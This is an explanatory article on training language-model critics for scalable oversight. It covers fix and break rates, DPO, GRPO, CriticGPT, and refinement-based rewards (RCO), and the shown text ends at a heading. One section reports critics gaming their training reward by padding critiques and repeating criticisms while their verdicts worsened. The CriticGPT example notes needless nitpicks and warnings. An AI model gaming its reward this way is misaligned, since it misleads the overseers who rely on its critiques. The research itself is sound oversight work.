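# Training critic models by how much their critiques improve a model's answers

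## What is a critic model, and what counts as a useful critique?

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique in ordinary language, saying what is wrong with the answer and usually how to fix it. Another model, or the same one, then reads the critique and rewrites the answer. People who work on oversight care about critics because, as Xi, Huang and colleagues point out in *Critique-RL* (2025), models now take on reasoning and programming tasks that are hard even for humans, which makes the models hard to supervise. If a critic finds an error, the supervisor only has to confirm it, which is easier than finding it. The search for methods of this kind is called scalable oversight.

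*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) includes an exchange about a bag of chips. The 300-gram bag holds five servings of 250 calories each, and someone with a daily target of 2,000 calories has already eaten 1,800. How many grams of chips can they still eat? The first answer was a short Python program. It correctly calculated that 200 calories remained, but then multiplied them by 4 "grams per calorie", a figure that appears nowhere in the question. The result was 800 grams, more than two and a half bags.

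The critic was a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Yu and colleagues had trained to write critiques. Its critique was that the question gave no basis for the 4. It suggested calculating the calories in the whole bag from the servings, then dividing the remaining calories by the calories per gram. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an older and smaller model, rewrote the program that way. The bag holds 1,250 calories, or about 4.17 per gram, so the remaining 200 calories come to 48 grams, which is correct.

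The critique still contained two mistakes. It described the program's invented figure as four calories per gram, which would have been nearly correct, but the program used four grams per calorie. It also objected that the program computed the maximum number of grams a person could eat, which was the right quantity to compute. Another critic also objected to the 4, but the conversion it proposed was wrong too. The revision that followed multiplied five servings by the weight of the whole bag and arrived at 1,500 grams.

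The actor is the model that writes a first answer and then, after reading a critique, a second one, called the revision. Papers also call the actor the generator, policy, solver or refiner. In the chips example, the first answer came from a benchmark, so LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote only the revision, but in training one model normally writes both. The chips question has a single number for an answer, so a program can compare 48 with an answer key. A checker is any procedure that mechanically decides whether an answer is right, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests for code. Many requests have no checker. Another of Yu and colleagues' cases asks for a recipe for koldskål, a cold Danish dessert, and no answer key can settle which of two recipes is better. For such requests, researchers use a judge model, a language model that compares or scores the answers.

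### Three meanings of "useful"

One way to assess a critique is to read it and rate its quality. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) give a judge model the question, the first answer and the critique, but no revision. The judge rates whether the critique is valid, specific, important, actionable and faithful to the answer. Yu and colleagues similarly asked human raters which of two critiques was more accurate, thorough, clear and constructive. Such scores measure standalone critique quality, and they save compute because the actor doesn't have to be run. Raters preferred the successful chips critique, mainly for its thoroughness, even though its units were muddled.

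A critic can also be useful by correctly judging whether an answer is right. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the critic ends each critique with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", which anyone who can check the answer can score. Discrimination is the critic's ability to get these verdicts right. Xi and colleagues distinguish it from what they call helpfulness, and the chips case shows the difference. Both critics correctly judged the program to be faulty, but only one gave advice that led to 48. A critic could even have perfect discrimination without explaining anything, by writing only "right" under every right answer and "wrong" under every wrong one.

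The user wants a better answer. Where a checker exists, that means a wrong answer becomes right. Where none exists, it means a judge model prefers the revision to the first answer, and Yu and colleagues call the probability of that preference critique utility. Improvement is the most direct of these measures, but it is hard to attribute to the critique. Kim and colleagues point out that a capable actor may improve its answer without following the critique, and that an actor may be unable to carry out sound advice. They therefore also score uptake, which they call adherence and which measures how far the revision does what the critique asked. A critic can also score well on improvement by giving away the answer, since almost any actor would produce a perfect revision if told only "the answer is 48".

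If a critique's high rating or correct verdict reliably predicts a better revision, developers can train critics on judgments of the critiques themselves, saving a good deal of money and computing time by not running the actor. Otherwise, they risk producing critics that impress readers without improving the answers.

### Counting fixes and breaks

Revision can also do harm, since an actor may abandon a right answer after reading a mistaken critique. Two rates keep track of this. The fix rate is the share of wrong first answers that become right after revision. The break rate is the share of right first answers that become wrong. If *p* is the actor's accuracy before any critique, then

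final accuracy = *p* × (1 − break rate) + (1 − *p*) × (fix rate)

The break-rate term counts the right answers that stay right, and the fix-rate term counts the wrong answers that become right. For example, an actor that gets 60 of 100 questions right (*p* = 0.60) could be paired with either of two imaginary critics.

| | Fix rate | Break rate | Wrong answers fixed (of 40) | Right answers broken (of 60) | Final accuracy |
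|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 10 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Critic B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 16 | 12 | 0.64 |

Critic B's critiques lead the model to correct six more wrong answers than critic A's do, but also to change nine more right answers to wrong ones, so the model ends up with three fewer right answers overall. A developer who counted only the corrections would choose critic B, even though critic A improves the model's answers more.

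Whether revision helps depends on the actor's starting accuracy, *p*. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that revision helps only when the fix rate exceeds the break rate multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). That multiplier is 1.5 for the actor above, 3 at an accuracy of 0.75, and 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, a break rate above one in nineteen would outweigh the gains even if the critic led the actor to fix every error. If the two critics' rates stayed the same, critic B would stop helping once the actor's accuracy passed two thirds, and critic A once it passed five sixths. Critic B would be better than critic A at accuracies below one half. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) singles out this base-rate effect as a concern for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

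The formula is exact for one set of questions, but the rates depend on the particular combination of models, instructions and tasks. Reitich warns against treating them as fixed properties of a model. The few errors that a strong actor still makes are probably harder to fix than the many errors of a weak one, so a fix rate measured on one actor does not reliably predict the rate for another.

The rates in this calculation have several names in the literature. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the fix rate the critique score, and the share of right answers that survive the confidence level. Reitich uses the terms correction and corruption. Published tables also need checking before their figures go into the formula. Xie and colleagues define their two columns as shares of the wrong and of the right solutions, but the printed figures add up only as shares of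 all problems. Reported that way, critic A would have scores of 0.10 and 0.03, while the formula needs 0.25 and 0.05.

A rise in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.64 could come from critic B, with 16 repairs and 12 breakages. It could also come from four repairs and no breakages, which is what a critic with flawless verdicts would achieve if its advice worked one time in ten. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives the algebra behind this second case for a model that revises only when its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold. The same arithmetic applies when an actor revises only after a verdict of "incorrect". The fix rate is then the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, multiplied by the share of those that the actor repairs. The break rate is the share of right answers that the critic flags by mistake, multiplied by the share of those that the actor then spoils.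 Better discrimination between right and wrong answers reduces false alarms and raises the maximum number of repairs, but how many flagged errors actually get repaired depends on the advice and the actor.

Chen and colleagues warn that if a checking program cannot find the final answer in the actor's first response, it will normally mark that response wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. A revision that only makes the answer easier to find then counts as a fix. To avoid this confusion, they separately count the cases in which the program could read both the original and revised answers.

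All of this assumes a yes-or-no rule for success. Creative writing and long research reports have no such rule, so researchers usually report a judge model's preferences or scores instead.

### How a critic learns

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects examples, each with a question, an answer and a good critique, and trains the model to assign a higher probability to the words of the critique. The examples often come from people or a stronger model, an approach Xi and colleagues describe as expensive and hard to scale. Fine-tuning quickly teaches a critic the form of a critique, and many projects start with it. But the critic learns to imitate the examples, and the procedure doesn't test whether its critiques improve answers.

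In reinforcement learning, the critic learns from a score instead of an example. The critic writes a critique, a procedure converts the outcome into a number called the reward, and an update makes highly rewarded critiques more probable. The developer chooses what earns the reward, such as a correct verdict or a better revision. A reward for better revisions is called a refinement-based reward. Xi and colleagues and Xie and colleagues keep the actor frozen throughout, so the critic can raise its reward only by writing different critiques.

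Any reward is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model that chases it too hard may drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual brake is a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The critic then maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence between the trained critic and its starting point)

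where β sets the strength of the brake. For this objective there is an exact best solution, which Yu and colleagues use in their own derivation: each critique's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Suppose the critic is at first equally likely to write either of two critiques, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. With β = 1, the better critique ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to one, and little remains of the starting point.

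Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, turns that solution around. If the reward determines the new probabilities, then the new probabilities reveal the reward, up to a constant that is the same for every critique of a given answer. The constant cancels when two critiques of the same answer compete. A developer therefore needs only pairs, each with a preferred critique and a rejected one, and minimises

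−log σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred critique − log-ratio of the rejected critique])

Here a critique's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained critic to its probability under the starting model, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to learn from preferences with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty still applies because the formula includes the starting model.

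The choice of training algorithm is separate from the choice of what to reward, though the two are easy to confuse. The obvious use of DPO for critics is preference-based critique training, in which a person or a judge model picks the better of two critiques without looking at a revision. But DPO can use pairs from any source. Kim and colleagues use it to train the actor, with the revision as the preferred text and the first answer as the rejected one.

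Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that suits critics well. A reward means little without a baseline, since success on an easy question is weak evidence that the critique was good. Older methods train an extra network to predict the expected reward. That network is also called a critic, for example in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), but it outputs numbers rather than written critiques, so "value network" is a clearer name. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, removes this network and uses the average reward of several outputs for the same question as the baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this also saves the memory a value network would occupy.

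Applied to critics, the method runs as follows. The critic writes several critiques of one answer, the actor revises the answer once under each, and every revision earns a reward. Each critique's advantage is then

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the chips program and only one leads to the correct answer, 48 grams. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each, so the update makes the successful critique more likely. If all four revisions fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal for that answer. Xie and colleagues consider this a strength because it concentrates training on problems where the quality of the critique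 can make a difference.

Kim and colleagues see another advantage in this setup. The question, the first answer and the actor are the same for the whole group, so they can't explain why one critique scored higher than another. Luck still can, because an actor that reads the same critique twice may get the answer right once and wrong the next time. One revision per critique is therefore not enough to distinguish good advice from luck.

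## How are critics trained on preferences between critiques?

In preference-based critique training, a person or a judge model chooses between critiques of the same answer, and the critic learns from those choices.

### From comparisons to a trained critic

The developer usually starts with a critic that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning and has it write several critiques of one answer. A reader then chooses between the critiques after seeing the question, the answer and sometimes a description of a known error in the answer. The reader usually doesn't know who or what wrote each critique. The reader also doesn't see a revised answer, so the choice depends on how good the advice looks, whether or not the actor could follow it.

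In the older version of the recipe, these choices train a reward model, a network that reads a critique along with the question and answer and outputs a score, *r*. Its training minimises

−log σ(*r* of the preferred critique − *r* of the rejected critique)

with the same σ as in DPO. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring critique, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance. The critic then writes new critiques, and the reward model's scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the critic. DPO skips the reward model, which leaves the developer without a separate scorer for picking the best of many critiques later.

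*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train a small critic for coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task in many steps. The critic reads the record of the agent's work every five or ten steps and gives high-level advice. After supervised fine-tuning, only 29% of its critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 67% for the much larger model it learned from. Most of the rest pointed in the right direction but were too vague. To fix this, Gandhi and colleagues had the critic write ten critiques at each point, and a judge model picked the best and worst based on correctness and clarity. They kept a pair only if the best critique met both standards and the worst failed at least one.

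They then tested the critic with six agents on 500 real software issues. DPO raised the share of issues resolved by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning alone. The smallest gain was three issues, which could easily be luck, but all six agents improved. So the judge could pick out advice that helped without ever seeing what an agent did with it.

A long critique may contain six good points and one bad one, and a single preference doesn't show which is which. *IF-CRITIC* (2025), which trains critics to check an answer against a list of instructions, builds pairs of critiques that differ only in the passages where their verdicts disagree, so the training signal falls on those passages. Another problem is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the two critiques, so it can fall while the preferred critique becomes less probable, as long as the rejected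 one drops faster. *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to review research papers, adds a small term that rewards the model for making the preferred text more probable.

### CriticGPT

The best-known critic trained on preferences is OpenAI's CriticGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which contractors compare the model's answers and a reward model learns from their choices. As the answers improve, their mistakes get harder to see, and contractors may start rewarding wrong answers. OpenAI reported in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that critiques helped people find errors in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to critique Python code from real requests to ChatGPT.

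McAleese and colleagues trained their critics mostly on data from programs with bugs added on purpose. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug.

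Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

- whether it pointed out the inserted bug
- whether it missed any other clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained a fake problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, compared with the others

The reward model learned to predict the overall ranking, and PPO trained the critic against it.

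Sabotaging the code made critiques easier to compare. Raters who don't know where the bugs are can be swayed by good style, struggle to check obscure claims, and can't tell what a critique has left out. Contractors who compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code had an inserted bug and they had its description. Critics trained without any sabotaged code did much worse, at least in an automated version of the evaluation in which GPT-4 replaced the contractors.

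One of the paper's examples is a function that should open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". A directory with a similar name would pass this check, which is a security hole. CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer function. But it also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities", although the request was only for a function that returned a file.

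#### Results against human reviewers

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and suitably prompted ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker performance mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They also note that some people could surely outperform the models.

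The second test set consisted of natural ChatGPT errors that a contractor had caught earlier. It is more informative because a critic trained on inserted bugs has an advantage when tested on them.

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human reviewer | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Human reviewer with CriticGPT against a human reviewer alone | 60.4% |

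The margins are smaller on this set but still clear. The set has its own bias because it contains only bugs that a person found.

CriticGPT also worked outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two groups differ because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first, though selecting suspicious answers is part of a critic's purpose.

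#### Bugs caught against false alarms

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues describe this in terms of recall, the share of real problems that the critic reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are true. When trained with PPO alone, CriticGPT made more precise claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques could be less comprehensive on natural bugs.

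To control the balance, they used the reward model again when the critic was in use. Their search procedure forces the critic to quote another piece of the code and comment on it. It samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest scores, and extends each of those in four new ways, until it has 28 critiques. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + (length modifier × number of quoted passages)

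A higher modifier favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. Changing the modifier does not require retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate round of RLHF for each setting, which was too expensive. For the same reason, they did not test whether critiques led to a better ChatGPT, and assumed that catching more bugs would help.

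Pairing the critic with a person improved the balance further. Contractors received CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. Many deleted some, and fewer wrote new ones. These teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone. The teams' critiques weren't more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so people mostly helped by removing false alarms. However, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

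In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem passed all its tests, without running the code. An early critic's critiques of both solutions didn't help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, while the critic had one attempt at each critique.

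OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for deployment. They gave precision priority, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making when

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

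is greater than zero. Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm costs another 15. If the bug would have cost an hour, the comment is worth making at any probability above about 27%. If it would have cost only ten minutes, the reviewer has to be more than 80% sure. A critic that supplies rewards during training can afford many more false alarms, since no programmer has to read them, and Trębacz and colleagues therefore train the two separately. By their count, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments.

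### Labels from several models, or from choices between answers

CriticGPT needed months of contractors' work. Two other projects looked for cheaper ways to tell good critiques from bad ones.

MultiCritique, the method in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024), collects critiques of each answer from four models. GPT-4 then sorts the criticisms and merges the sound ones into a single critique. The idea is that one model's errors are less likely to be kept when its critique is compared with three others. The critic first learns to imitate the merged critiques, and is then trained with PPO against a reward model that was trained on preference pairs. The method isn't purely preference-based, since one filter uses revisions to screen the pairs.

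Critic-RM relies on people's choices between answers, which are far more plentiful than choices between critiques. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write ten critiques of each of two answers, each critique ending with a score from 1 to 10. They kept the pair and its critiques only if the answer that people preferred had the higher average score. The same model then either summarised the remaining critiques or rated them and kept the best two. They then trained Llama to write critiques like these and to give each answer a final score after reading its own critique.

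This method is closer to filtered imitation than to preference training, but it also judges critiques without using a revision. When a small Llama model corrected the answers, accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks still rose from 67.0% with critiques from the original 70-billion-parameter model to 74.3% with critiques from the trained one. Skipping the filter made the final scores less accurate.

### How critics learned to game the reward

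Critic-RM's filter checks whether a critique's score is right, but a critique can reach the right score for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens in generative reward models, which are critics that read two answers, criticise both and pick the better one. A guess is right half the time, so a reward for the verdict alone will often reinforce a worthless critique. In one example, the model correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution, but its critique praised that answer's structure and described both as factually correct. A human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors.

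For most of the models Wang and colleagues tested, 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, and for one small model the share was 44%. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match a human critique of the same answers closely enough, so a critique that described a real fault the human had missed could count as flawed.

Wang and colleagues then rewarded critiques for making the same main points as the human ones, using another model to compare them. On 49 examples that they had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged critiques correctly 73% of the time without a human critique and 92% of the time when it compared the main points. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is tiny, but OpenAI's contractors also judged critiques more consistently once they knew what the critique ought to find.

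Critics also learned to exploit this reward. Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the critique mentioned. The critic began producing too many criticisms, which raised its reward while its benchmark performance fell. They then switched to the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). If the human made three points and a critique makes 20, including all three, its recall is perfect but its F1 score is only 0.26.

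This worked at first, but with longer training the critic began to repeat identical criticisms and its outputs became extremely long. Its verdicts got worse while its reward for the critiques kept rising. Repetition probably increased the reward because each copy of a matching point could count as another match, which raises precision. Wang and colleagues told the model that made the comparisons to check for repeated arguments first. They also gave no credit for a critique when the verdict was wrong. Without that rule, the quality of the critiques stagnated or declined late in training.

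With these fixes, the critiques were more useful for editing. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote answers using critiques from either this critic or one trained only on verdicts, and was told to change only what the critiques called for. It solved 87.2% of a set of programming problems with critiques from this critic and 82.3% with critiques from the verdict-only one. On mathematics the difference was smaller, 68.4% against 67.0%.

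Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, take the idea further by training a model to list the points a good critique of a given pair of answers should cover. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or misstated, and the reward is

2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × misstated)

A critique that matches three of four points scores 0.86 if it omits the fourth and 0.75 if it misstates it, so omitting a point is better than getting it wrong. Repeating a point doesn't raise the score, because each point on the list counts only once. But a false criticism about something that isn't on the list doesn't lower the score. Li and colleagues found, however, that their critiques were about as long as those of rival methods, which suggests that the critic wasn't yet padding them. When they removed this reward, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17%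 to 26%.

### The case for judging critiques directly

The most practical argument for training on preferences is that rewarding critiques by their results takes a lot of computation. To reward one of Gandhi and colleagues' critiques this way, a developer would have to let the coding agent finish the task, which can take up to 150 steps, and repeat this for all ten critiques at every point. Gandhi and colleagues also kept critiques in the training data when the agent went on to fail, because success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

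Some critiques are also meant for people. A contractor who reads CriticGPT's comments needs them to be true, short and free of trivia. An actor can ignore a false alarm with little harm to its revision, or fix a program after a muddled hint that a person couldn't follow. A reward based on the revision would count such critiques as successes, but a rater can mark them down for the faults that would waste a person's time.

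The strongest argument for training on preferences concerns true criticisms that nobody can yet act on. Suppose a critic finds a gap in a long proof, and neither the actor nor any mathematician knows how to close it. Every revision fails, so a refinement-based reward gives the critique zero, just as it would a false one. Yet someone deciding whether to rely on the proof most needs to know about the gap. Raters who can confirm the gap can reward the critic for finding it.

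The methods above depend on raters who can recognise a true criticism. They worked best when someone already knew what was wrong, either because they had inserted the bug or because they had written their own critique. This limits the critic to faults people already know about. For example, McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critique that raters prefer may also fail to help the actor, as Yu and colleagues found when they compared training critics on preferences with training them on revisions.

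## How does a reward from judged revisions work, and does it beat critique preferences?

When a task has no answer key, a refinement-based reward comes from a judge model that compares the revised answer with the first one. The more often the revision wins, the more reward the critic gets. Yu and colleagues call their version Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). It did better than preference-based critique training with the same judge model for all five critics they tested. But the two training runs also differed in other ways, and a more closely matched experiment by Kim and colleagues found a much smaller advantage.

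### Scoring a critique by its revisions

Yu and colleagues collected 10,000 prompts from 14 datasets, covering dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. Four Llama chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered the prompts. The researchers kept 8,000 of the 40,000 answers, 2,000 from each model, and put each one through the same steps:

1. The critic writes four critiques of the answer.
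2. The model that wrote the answer revises it five times under each critique.
3. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each revision with the first answer. It does this twice with the order swapped, because judge models tend to favour an answer for its position.

A comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if it prefers the first answer. Each critique gets ten scores because the judge compares each of its five revisions with the first answer in both orders. The average of these scores estimates the critique utility. For example, if the judge prefers three revisions in both orders, calls the fourth a tie both times, and prefers the first answer to the fifth both times, the scores add up to 7 and the utility is 0.7.

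Each answer requires 20 revisions and 40 judgments. Training one critic takes 160,000 revisions and 320,000 judgments in total, none of which a person has to read.

For mathematics, the judge also gets a reference answer, so the reward is close to one from a checker. For the other tasks it gets only the prompt and the two answers, and no code is run. The utility also measures only how often the revisions win, not by how much, so a revision that tidies one clumsy sentence can score as highly as one that corrects a false conclusion.

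### Turning utilities into a training target

RCO starts from the usual objective with a KL penalty and uses critique utility (CU) as the reward. The best solution gives each critique *c* the probability

*p*\*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) × exp(CU(*c*)/β) / *Z*

where *p*(*c*) is the critique's probability under the starting critic and β is the strength of the penalty. *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. It equals the average of exp(CU/β) over everything the starting critic might write about that answer, which nobody can compute exactly. DPO never needs *Z*, which cancels within each pair, but RCO has to estimate it from the four critiques:

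*Z* ≈ [exp(CU₁/β) + exp(CU₂/β) + exp(CU₃/β) + exp(CU₄/β)] / 4

Taking logarithms of the equation for *p*\* gives

log(*p*\*(*c*)/*p*(*c*)) = CU(*c*)/β − log *Z*

Everything on the right is available before training begins, so each critique has a numerical target. Training adjusts the critic until its log-ratio for the critique, the same quantity as in DPO, comes close to that target. The loss for one answer is

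½ × average over the four critiques of [log-ratio − (CU/β − log *Z*)]²

The squared error comes from Direct Reward Optimisation, which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. They designed it for individually scored responses, which they point out are more plentiful than preference pairs.

Suppose that four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and that β is 0.5.

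| Utility | exp(CU/β) | Target for new probability ÷ old probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.05 | 1.78 |
| 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.44 |

The second column averages about 3.40, which is the estimate of *Z*, and dividing each entry by this average gives the third column. The best critique should become 1.78 times as likely, and the worst less than half as likely. The critique with a utility of 0.6 becomes slightly less likely, even though its revisions usually beat the first answer, because its entry in the second column is below the average, which the exponential raises by giving the best critique extra weight.

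The targets depend only on the differences between the four utilities. If all four rose by 0.1, every entry in the second column would grow by the same factor, and so would *Z*, so the targets would not change. If all four were equal, every target would be 1, and the loss would pull the critic back towards its original behaviour on that answer.

DPO uses only which critique in a pair won, so it would learn the same way from utilities of 0.9 and 0.2 as from 0.6 and 0.5. RCO's targets multiply the better critique's likelihood relative to the other's by about 4 in the first pair, but by only 1.2 in the second. Yu and colleagues suggest that this finer grading is one reason their method works better.

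The experiments used a β of 0.1, which makes the targets much more extreme. The same four utilities would then give ratios of about 3.74, 0.19, 0.07 and 0.003, so only the best critique gains. No ratio can exceed 4, because the estimate of *Z* includes each critique's own exponential.

A small β also amplifies sampling error. If a critique's true utility is 0.75, an estimate from five revisions is typically off by about 0.2, and at a β of 0.1 that error changes exp(CU/β) by a factor of seven. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that four critiques and five revisions may be too few for accurate estimates.

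The researchers collect all the critiques, revisions and scores before RCO training begins, and the critic then trains on the same 32,000 critiques five times. In GRPO, the critic instead keeps writing new critiques during training and getting rewards for them. RCO is simpler to run, but it can only reinforce advice that the starting critic gave.

### Results against critique preferences

Yu and colleagues call their version of preference-based critique training Direct Preferences of Critique Optimization, or DPCO. For each answer, Qwen compares the first critique with the second and the third with the fourth. It is instructed to consider six qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and tone, and to concentrate on the suggestions for improvement. The critic then learns from these preferences through DPO. The unsuccessful critic in the chips example, whose advice led to an answer of 1,500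 grams, was trained this way.

They tested the critics on 2,500 prompts from datasets not used in training. Five actor models answered the prompts, and each wrote one revision per critique. One of the actors, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, had not been used in training. GPT-4 replaced Qwen as the judge so that a critic could not score well just by matching Qwen's judging preferences. The figures below are utilities multiplied by 100. Auto-J and UltraCM are existing models that other researchers trained to evaluate answers or give feedback.

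| Starting critic | Untrained | DPCO | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

RCO also beat DPCO on each of the five tasks with every critic. The gap was widest, at 11.4 points, with the LLaMA-3-8B critic, which Yu and colleagues chose for most of their further tests. It was about 5 points with Auto-J and UltraCM.

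The better a critic was at the start, the less DPCO helped it. UltraCM, the weakest, gained ten points, while LLaMA-3-8B, the strongest, lost three. All five critics ended up between 72 and 75. The actors scored 72.6 when they revised without a critique, so training on critique preferences mostly brought the critics to a level where their advice made little difference on average.

In Yu and colleagues' results, RCO's average utility over the five critics was about 11 points higher than DPCO's in both dialogue and mathematics, 6 or 7 points higher in question answering, and about 5 points higher in summarisation and code. This differs from their claim that DPCO performed comparably to RCO in dialogue and summarisation and that RCO's clear advantage was in complex reasoning.

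RCO trains for utility, which gives it an advantage in this test. Accuracy is a more independent measure. On GSM8K, which contains school-level arithmetic word problems, the actors' first answers were right 42.1% of the time. Accuracy after revision, with the LLaMA-3-8B critic and with no critic, was as follows:

| Critique used for the revision | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
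| None | 54.4% | 22.9% |
| Untrained critic | 58.1% | 25.4% |
| DPCO | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| RCO | 71.0% | 32.3% |

DPCO beat the untrained critic on GSM8K but did worse than it on MATH, where the actors would have done better without DPCO's critiques. RCO beat the untrained critic by about 7 points or more on both. The differences were small on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, where revisions passed the tests 39.3% of the time with the untrained critic, 39.0% with DPCO and 41.1% with RCO.

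DPCO also usually did better than its results with the LLaMA-3-8B critic suggest. Yu and colleagues tested five critics on ten benchmarks, and DPCO beat the untrained critic on accuracy in 43 of the 50 comparisons. With LLaMA-2-13B as the critic, for example, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 44.9% to 57.2%, more than half of RCO's gain. RCO beat DPCO in all 50 comparisons, though once by only 0.04 points. The results include only final accuracy, so they don't show whether RCO's critiques fixed more wrong answers or broke fewer right ones.

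RCO also improved the critics' judgment. On RewardBench, a test in which a model picks the better of two answers, the LLaMA-3-8B critic scored 69.7% before training, 65.6% after DPCO and 77.6% after RCO. Neither method trains a critic to compare answers, so the improvement suggests that by learning to give useful advice, the critic also learned something about what makes an answer good.

### What human raters preferred

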